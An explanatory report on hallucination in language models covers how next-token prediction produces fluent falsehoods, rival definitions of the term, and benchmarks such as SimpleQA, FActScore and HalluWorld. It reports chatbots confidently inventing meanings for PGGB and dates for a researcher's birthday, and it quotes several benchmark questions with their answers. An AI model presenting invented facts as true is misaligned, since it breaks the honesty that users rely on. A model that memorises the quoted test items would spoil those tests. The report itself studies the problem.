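# Hallucination in Language Models: What Counts as One and Why Text Prediction Produces It

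## What is happening when a language model states a falsehood with confidence?

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large collection of text and writes by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek all run on such models. The models sometimes produce false statements that are as fluent as their correct answers. Researchers call this hallucination.

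In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, without web search. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The PanGenome Graph Builder is a real PGGB, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed in *Building pangenome graphs* to represent the variation among many genomes in one graph. None of the chatbots mentioned it, and none replied "I don't know".

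The three answers are plausible, stated as fact, and false. They are plausible partly because each phrase sounds as if it belongs somewhere, in a statistics manual, a stock listing or an online shop. An answer can sound plausible in this way and still fail a simple check. The initials of Claude's fund are P, H, G, G, I and F, with no B. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the letters better with "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", but no such bureau exists. That example comes from notes from an MIT lecture in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026). ChatGPT's reply opened with a caveat that the letters mean different things in different contexts, but it still stated the expansion as fact, without warning that it might be an invention.

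In this report, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, though researchers also use the word more broadly and more narrowly. A factual error is any false claim in the output, so a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess is a factual error but not a hallucination in this sense.

### How the answer gets written

Before a model predicts anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most English words stay whole, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy in their university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) puts a typical model's vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model receives each token as an ID number, without direct access to its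 letters, which is why chatbots for a long time miscounted the r's in "strawberry". This may also help explain a fund name whose initials don't fit, though nobody has checked.

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

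The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. When a user asks a question, every factor is also conditional on that question.

A model answers questions by the same loop. If someone asks it who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and many pages about Darwin. Once "Charles" is there, "Darwin" is a probable next token too.

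One can only reconstruct what happened with PGGB, since the probabilities behind the three answers are not public. The training text also contains many cases in which "stands for" precedes a run of capitalised words with matching initials. If it rarely paired PGGB with its real expansion, the model relies mostly on that general pattern, and the probability spreads over many words that begin with P. The program picks one. After "Polynomial", the word "Gaussian" is no longer strange, and after both of them "Gradient" is quite natural. The program never compares the phrase with a record of what PGGB means, but it made no such comparison for Darwin either, and it produced the true answer and the false one by the same procedure.

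In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and that the design of a particular model can add more. They reject the idea that the main cause is generating one word at a time, which could commit a model to a sentence it has no correct way to finish. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a chain of next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

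### What pretraining measures

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. The parameters first get useful values during pretraining, when a training program runs through trillions of tokens of real text, much of it from the web. At each position the model assigns its probabilities, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that is actually there. The average penalty is called the loss, which Barolo describes as how "surprised" the model is by the real next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

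Suppose the text is "So long and thanks for all the fish". With the textbook's probabilities and natural logarithms, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, at "all" and −ln 0.77, or 0.26, at "the", which gives an average of 0.54 over the two tokens. If the text were "So long and thanks for that", the penalty at "that" would be −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The penalty is zero when the model gives the token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

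The training calculation does not take into account whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and the model gets only examples of fluent language. If a page gives someone's birthday, training on that page raises the probability of the printed date, whether or not it is correct.

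In practice, a model still needs a good deal of knowledge to predict text well. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples, a sentence that ends by naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* and another that ends with the square root of 4. A model that puts high probability on "Virginia Woolf" and "2" will have a lower loss, because the training text states these facts often and nearly always correctly. The model therefore learns facts as regularities of the text. When the text mentions a fact once or not at all, training favours the right answer much less strongly, and Kalai and colleagues prove in a 2026 paper that some errors must occur even when every training sentence is true.

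### From base model to assistant

Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues text. When the text is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this work into three parts. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. In preference tuning, people compare alternative responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The newest part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applies where a program can check the result, as in mathematics.

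A signal about correctness can therefore enter at this stage, when a checker rejects a wrong sum or a human rater notices an invention. This happens late in training, and early systems devoted little computation to it. For InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built on GPT-3, Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for instruction tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. The two stages together used under 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining, though the proportion may well be higher in current models. Post-training works by shifting probabilities, and the finished assistant still writes token by token. All three chatbots that failed on PGGB had been through post-training.

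### Three meanings of "confident"

People describe hallucinations as confident falsehoods, but "confident" can refer to the tone of the sentence, the probability of its tokens, or the percentage the model states when a user asks how sure it is. A model can be confident in one of these senses and not in another.

Readers first notice an answer's tone, which *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls linguistic assertiveness, contrasting "it is certain that" with "there is a possibility that". How much certainty a phrase conveys depends on the reader. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer seemed to express. The English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers read strongly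 worded answers as less certain than speakers of most other languages.

A language model's tone may not show how much probability it gives an answer. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply was as flat as a correct one would have been. If a single date had held 90 per cent of the probability, three independent random draws would have all been different less than 3 per cent of the time. It is much more likely that the model had spread its probability over many dates.

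Token probability is also a flawed measure of confidence, because it applies to a particular wording, while a reader cares about the meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the three wordings had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, each would be below 0.5, even though the model would be giving Paris a total probability of 0.95. To address this, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

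The token probability of an answer also depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open models answer questions from four datasets and state the probability that each answer was right. They then kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed and measured the token probability of the answers after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt. Some of the difference is probably due to form, since a prompt that asks for a short guess makes a short answer more likely. The effect of the prompt is a reason to be careful with any claim that a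 model "was 73 per cent sure".

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such reports may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the grounds the model has for its answer. Terranova and colleagues found signs of this across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five. They were also poorly calibrated, where calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the answer's letter was the best calibrated of the signals tested, agreement among ten repeated answers came second, and stated percentages came last. When the models wrote free-form answers, however,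 average token probability did worse than the hedges in their wording (a calibration error of 0.537 against 0.490). In free text, a high token probability may mean little more than that the phrase reads smoothly.

The PGGB answers were confident in tone, but the published example includes no token probabilities or stated percentages, so we can't tell whether they were confident in either of the other senses. If the loss contains no term for truth, why do models invent some kinds of fact so much more often than others, and would cleaner text help? Do a model's probabilities distinguish an invented expansion from a real one? If they do, why didn't the three assistants, all post-trained, answer that they didn't know?

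## What counts as a hallucination?

The PGGB answers are easy to classify because they are false and give the reader no sign of it. Other outputs are harder to classify, such as a summary that adds a true detail missing from the article, or a chatbot's answer that repeats a mistake it learned from an encyclopedia. Whether these are hallucinations depends on whether we compare the output with a source text, the world or the training data. Researchers still use all three standards.

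### From translations to facts about the world

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word's use in computer science to image processing, where it meant adding plausible detail to a picture, which was useful for tasks such as raising its resolution. The word came to mean a fault when neural networks began to write text.

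In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that many common designs of translation system could produce them. The standard for translation is fairly clear, since a translation should have the same content as the original. In one example from the survey by Ji and colleagues, a Chinese sentence about Michael going to a bookstore on Thursday is translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore".

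Summaries needed a finer standard, because even a bad summary is usually about the right subject. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any stretch of words that the input document did not support, even if those words were true. One article in their study reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but did not give the year of the election. A model wrote "2016" in its summary, which counted as a hallucination even though the year was correct.

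Maynez and colleagues sorted the unsupported words by where the material came from. In an intrinsic hallucination, the model misuses material from the document. For example, the article mentioned Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, and one summary called Khan a "former London mayor". In an extrinsic hallucination, the model adds material from elsewhere, such as "2016", or the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith.

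Three annotators then judged one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73 to 79 per cent of the summaries from four computer systems, and in 77 per cent of the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce those articles. The journalists had presumably added things they knew, whereas over 90 per cent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. A count of unsupported details can't separate these two cases. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept an unsupported detail if it was true and made the summary better.

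Their study depends on the distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model was given, and factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. "2016" was factual but unfaithful, while a summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is faithful but not factual. But Ji and colleagues mention work that treated the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

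Ji and colleagues also kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is extrinsic. The two sets of definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and the summary has "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because both pieces come from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' definition it would be extrinsic, because it contradicts nothing in the article.

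Both versions were hard to apply to chatbots, because users often supply a question and no document. Ji and colleagues had already noted that question-answering research treated world knowledge as the source. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on language models used "hallucination" only for false statements and for invented ones that nobody could verify. Later surveys included both standards. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, describes a scheme with "factuality hallucinations", which conflict with the world, and "faithfulness hallucinations", which conflict with the user's instructions, the context or the output's own logic. The working definition follows the factual standard and adds a condition about how a statement is presented.

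### The training data as the standard

In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) think this shift to checking output against the world was a mistake. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and for some questions people disagree about who that authority is. They propose comparing the output only with what the model had access to. An extrinsic hallucination is then output that is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input.

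They illustrate the difference between hallucinations and factual errors with the Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Games. That answer was wrong by December 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the input. In a third example, a model describes the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. This is an extrinsic hallucination because the training data contains nothing about such a shop.

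The proposal is useful in practice because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Declining to answer when its uncertainty is high will reduce a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while an out-of-date model needs newer information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) has adopted the separation for its experiments.

However, checking a statement against the training data is probably no easier than checking it against the world, because outsiders usually can't search the data behind a commercial model. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that don't exist. They also treat conflicting data leniently, and don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Trillions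 of tokens of web text probably contain some support for most popular myths, so a model's statement that the Earth is flat might not count as a hallucination under this rule.

### A definition that leaves the standard open

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) let the standard for what counts as a hallucination vary from task to task, but require researchers to state it. In their opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the text, while one who works on factual questions might not, because the reply is true.

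The definition has five parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations of the two are admissible. A document, a database or a game of chess can serve as W.
- The view function, V, picks out the part of W that is relevant to the input x and available to the model.
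- The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The atomic claims, C(y), are the separate statements in the output y that one can check one by one.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world, the policy and the input.

An output y is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false:

there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P

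We can break the Holmes example into these parts, though Liu and colleagues do not. The input x is the passage together with the question. The reply contains two claims, that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. Suppose W is the passage, V includes all of it, and P ranks it above anything the model learned in training. T then labels the first claim unknown, because the passage doesn't mention whether Holmes is fictional, and the second false, because the passage gives him an address. One false claim is enough to make the reply a hallucination.

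Suppose instead that W is the real world and that P ranks real-world facts above the passage. Both claims are then true, so the same reply is not a hallucination. The researchers in the example agree about the model and what it wrote, and disagree only about W and P.

Readers can still disagree about what a claim means. A strict reader could object that "no real address" doesn't contradict a passage about a fictional address. Liu and colleagues concede that the designer of each test has to decide what a claim means before T can label it.

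The view function, V, is less useful for deciding whether an answer is a hallucination than for choosing a remedy. In another of the paper's examples, a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. V is empty because the model has no documents to consult, but the answer is still a hallucination. One possible remedy is a search engine, which gives the model a larger view of the same world.

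The definition also covers actions. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent (a model that operates a browser) that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The action implies a false claim about the page. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from choosing a bad plan based on true beliefs.

Some claims that a model makes up are labeled "unknown" and so don't count as hallucinations. When a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, a model invents a capital and gives the country two million people. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital, so the invented capital is false. The population is only unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination by itself, even though the model made it up too. The year "2016" in the Goldsmith summary is also unknown, because the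 article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Liu and colleagues say their definition includes the earlier ones, but to include the one that Maynez and colleagues used, W needs an extra rule that whatever the article leaves out is false. In their own summary example, Liu and colleagues call the article a "complete and authoritative" description of events, which could be read as such a rule.

### Six test cases

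The table applies four definitions to the same six cases. Some verdicts are inferences from the wording, because the people who proposed the definitions did not discuss every case.

| Case | Unsupported by the source (Maynez and colleagues) | Plausible falsehood presented as fact (working sense) | Inconsistent with training data or input (Bang and colleagues) | False in the stated reference world (Liu and colleagues) |
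|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds a true detail that the article lacks | Yes | No | Yes, because the input does not support it | No, unless the rules make omissions false |
| A model guesses a birthday and happens to be right | Does not apply | No | Yes, if the date is not in the training data | No, if W is the real world |
| A model repeats a falsehood from its training text | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes if W is the real world, no if W is the training text |
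| A model states a fact that is out of date | Does not apply | Yes | No | Depends on the date of W |
| A user asks for a story and the model invents a detective | Does not apply | No | Yes, by the wording | No, if W is the world of the story |
| A model gives a wrong answer and marks it as a guess | Does not apply | No | Yes, by the wording | Outside the definition, unless the model states a probability |

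The disagreement over true details that are missing from the source is about what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. In other settings, even a true addition can do harm. If a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training data, Ji and colleagues count that as a hallucination because the address was not in the source.

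Whether a lucky guess counts as a hallucination depends on whether the word describes the statement or the way the model arrived at it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it had guessed the right date on a fourth attempt, it would have arrived at that answer the same way. A definition based on truth would count only the three wrong dates as hallucinations, while the definition in *HalluLens* would count all four, assuming the date was missing from the training data. A user who only needs the date will care whether it is true, but for someone trying to repair the model, the correct guess is evidence of the same fault as the wrong ones.

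Bang and colleagues do not count the copied falsehood or the outdated fact as a hallucination, because the model has reproduced its training data correctly and the fault lies in the data or in the passage of time. The reader is still misled in both cases. Liu and colleagues want researchers to date the reference they check answers against, for example by using a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. The Tokyo answer is true according to a snapshot from 2023 but false according to one from late 2024.

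A definition of hallucination is too broad if it includes fiction the user requested. The wording in *HalluLens* would include an invented detective in a requested story, because he is as inconsistent with the training data as the invented bookstore, though Bang and colleagues surely don't mean to include him. The working sense excludes him because the model does not present him as fact. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the user's request is part of the interaction history, so it can help determine which world applies.

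Whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination depends on whether the definition requires confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that it should, because a hedge gives readers a reason to check the answer. They examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that many published hallucination rates include answers that the researchers themselves would rather have left out.

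Liu and colleagues instead treat a hedge such as "X is likely true" as a claim about the probability of X. Splitting the output into parts must not change that claim to "X is true". They can assess it only if the model commits to something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70 per cent.

### Is a single definition possible?

Kees van Deemter had warned of this kind of confusion in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). He examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in systems that turn data into text, concluded that the field was still unclear about important aspects of evaluation, and proposed a logic-based synthesis of the existing classifications.

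The history of the word "extrinsic" supports his complaint. It has meant material from outside the document, then a statement that the document neither supports nor contradicts, and then a statement inconsistent with the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the last two meanings into one definition, although a statement can fit one and not the other. For example, the article did not support the year "2016" in the Goldsmith summary, but the model had most likely learned it from its training data.

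In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no question. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably does little harm. Under a definition like that of Liu and colleagues, both summaries count equally as hallucinations. So do a long biography with one wrong date and a biography that is false throughout, because a single false claim is enough.

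Liu and colleagues would answer van Deemter's complaint by asking researchers to state W, V and P every time. This works well in a game of chess, where a program can check any claim about the board. They admit that no complete reference exists for open questions about the world, so W will be a limited source such as a knowledge base or a set of clinical guidelines. Evaluators would then judge agreement with that source instead of truth, and could count a true answer as a hallucination where the source is wrong. The conflict policy may also be subjective. Still, a stated standard helps readers interpret a claim such as "this method reduces hallucinations by 40 per cent", which means little unless they know what the researchers compared the outputs with.

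In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts and errors. A model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors. Their theorems hold however one divides the texts, so they do not need to settle what counts as a hallucination in difficult cases. They compare this to the theory of classification, which applies to sorting pictures of dogs from pictures of cats without anyone having to decide about a picture that contains both. For hallucinations, they suggest counting plausible texts with one or more falsehoods as errors.

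That is enough for a proof about why errors occur, but to measure a real model, someone must decide which texts count as errors, which raises every dispute in the table again. Kalai and colleagues also accept Reiter's point about severity when they discuss scoring, noting that a made-up acronym is less serious than a made-up elevator capacity limit.

### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication". Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too well established to replace. The debate is still useful because most of the alternative terms imply a theory about the cause.

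"Hallucination" suggests faulty perception. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object that the word presents a chatbot as a machine that misperceives the world but is still trying to convey what it believes (quoted in Times Higher Education). A chatbot answering the PGGB question without web search had nothing to misperceive. Ji and colleagues defend the word on the narrower ground of how the output looks, which implies nothing about how the error arose. In their comparison, a reader can't easily tell hallucinated text from sound text, just as a person having a hallucination can't easily tell it from a real perception.

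Hicks and colleagues prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about their article, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues think the term fits because chatbots cannot be concerned with truth and were designed to produce text that looks as if it could be true. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The soft charge is safer because it doesn't depend on chatbots having intentions, and the wording of their *Correction* (2024) shows that they are not confident chatbots have any.

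This name attributes hallucination to the system's purpose. It fits pretraining quite well, since the loss contains no term for truth, but it fits post-training less well, since a correct answer can earn a reward there. A model trained this way might still pursue the reward and be indifferent to the truth. Settling that would require examining what the model represents internally, which can't be judged from the quality of its prose.

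Bullshit can also be true. If the PGGB answer was bullshit because of how the model produced it, then so was the correct answer about Darwin. Some people similarly hold that a language model hallucinates all the time and is sometimes right. Maynez and colleagues came close to this view in 2020, when they wrote that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". The model does use the same procedure for true and false answers, but a word that applies to every output doesn't help identify the ones that mislead people. The probabilities or internal states behind a true answer could also still differ from those behind a false one.

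"Confabulation" comes from clinical psychology and neurology, where it describes patients who, often after brain damage, fill gaps in their memory with false stories without intending to deceive. Calling a model's error a confabulation therefore implies that the model lacks the knowledge or can't reach it. Kim and colleagues propose reserving the term for such errors and identifying them by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and settings for the random choice of tokens, without adding hints. If the right answer never appears, the error is a confabulation. If it appears at least once, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a term from a well-known experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

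The test turns a dispute about names into a measurement. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels. The labels still depend on how many paraphrases one tries, because with more of them a confabulation may turn out to be a semantic illusion. The reverse can't happen, so the measured share of confabulations is only an upper limit on the knowledge that the model can't reach.

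The labels also depart from the definition they are meant to apply. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a false expansion of PGGB and never gives the right one under other instructions. If it replies "I don't know" under even one of those other instructions, Kim and colleagues classify the question as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though the user who asked the original question received a confident falsehood.

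## How are false statements detected and counted?

To measure how often a model hallucinates, researchers apply a definition of hallucination to hundreds or thousands of outputs, mostly in one of two ways. They ask short questions with known answers and grade each reply, or they let the model write at length, split the text into claims and check each one. Both methods produce errors, and the same set of grades can give very different "hallucination rates" depending on how the rate is calculated.

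### Grading short answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A human trainer wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a web page that supports the answer. Each question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The trainer then read replies from four OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in the test if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

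Because the trainers picked questions that models got wrong, an error rate on SimpleQA doesn't indicate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. The rate is more useful for comparing models.

To run SimpleQA, researchers put each question to a model, and a second model compares the reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because the rules count a contradiction of the reference answer as an error even when it is hedged. Some replies graded incorrect are therefore not hallucinations under this report's working definition.

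The benchmark has errors too. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to a third trainer, and the grading model marked 56 of that person's answers incorrect. The researchers checked those 56 by hand and found that 15 were actually correct. Seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the trainer's source. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions or the reference answers, so the researchers estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3 per cent. One ambiguous question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Another had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Sometimes reputable sources disagree, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

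An error of three percentage points in the answer key hardly matters for GPT-4o, which got 60.8 per cent of the questions wrong. But *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search reaches 95.1 per cent, so faults in the key could explain more than half of its remaining errors. The grading model causes a similar problem. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with only two, but the third trainer, whose answers were being graded, was nearly always right. The grader's mistakes therefore made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" grades in that sample.

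### Splitting long answers into claims

A single grade doesn't suit a biography in which most sentences are right and a few are wrong, so *FActScore* (2023) scores each claim separately. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, first extracts the atomic claims, then checks whether a chosen source, such as an encyclopedia, supports each one.

Suppose a model writes, "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist born in 1809, published *On the Origin of Species* in 1869." This splits into five claims: Darwin was English, he was a naturalist, he was born in 1809, he published *On the Origin of Species*, and the book came out in 1869. It came out in 1859, so a good encyclopedia supports four of the five and the sentence scores 0.8. In general, for a text y and a source C:

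f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) ÷ (all claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it responds to. Under a definition in which one false claim makes a sentence a hallucination, the whole Darwin sentence is one, but its correct parts still count toward FActScore.

If the encyclopedia happened to omit Darwin's birth year, the score would fall to 0.6, although 1809 is correct. *OpenFActScore* lists three assumptions behind the method:

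- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. A vague claim, such as "Darwin was the greatest naturalist of his age", breaks this assumption.
- All claims matter equally, so Reiter's objection about severity applies here too.
- The source does not contradict itself. A collection of web pages that gave both dates for Nixon's retirement would.

The score also measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that have support. A model that writes two safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full, useful page with a few errors. When a model declines to answer a prompt, the average excludes that prompt.

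Later systems replaced the fixed source with the web. The most widely used is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. For each claim, a model writes a Google query and reads the results, repeats this up to five times, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that the search service returns only snippets of pages. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported, and an ambiguous snippet may lead it to accept a false one.

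Fan and colleagues built a judge that fetches full texts, including PDFs, and gives two verdicts on each claim: whether the cited source is real and correctly identified, and whether it supports the claim. In one of their examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this error.

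To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of the verdicts about content. SAFE matched their consensus 81.8 per cent of the time. The new judge matched it 87.9 per cent of the time, so it still disagreed on about one claim in eight. The sample is small and comes from one field, and the agreement figures don't show whether the judge's mistakes raise or lower a model's measured hallucination rate.

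### Artificial worlds with a complete answer key

Both procedures depend on a reference that may be wrong or incomplete. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, avoid much of this problem by asking models about small worlds whose full state is stored in a computer program. They apply the unified definition of hallucination and can vary its reference world, view function and conflict policy one at a time.

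The first setting is a gridworld, a simulated map of squares with rooms, doors and objects. It has 33 levels and 839 questions. A model might have to say whether an object is present, how many there are, which state a door is in, or what will happen if a fire spreads. On some levels a notice board contradicts what the model has observed, and the conflict policy is to trust the observation. The program gets the right answers from the simulation's state, so nobody has to label them. In the second setting, the program takes a chess position from a real puzzle and plays 14 random legal moves to make memorized games less useful. It then asks about the board, and a chess engine supplies the answers.

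The third setting is closer to real work. The researchers recorded an AI agent working on a Linux computer, and GPT-5.4 wrote 529 questions about the recordings, using records of how the files had changed. The labels are less reliable in this setting because a mistake by GPT-5.4 could end up in the answer key.

On the gridworld questions, GPT-5.5 was wrong 5.0 per cent of the time. Its error rate was 0.4 per cent for things it could currently see, 5.9 per cent for things it had to remember, and 25.3 per cent for cause and effect. Kimi K2.6 was wrong only 9.3 per cent of the time overall, but 47.4 per cent of the time on cause and effect. The way the program presented the world also affected the error rate. GPT-4o-mini was wrong 18.8 per cent of the time when it received a list of objects and 39.5 per cent of the time when it received a map drawn in text characters.

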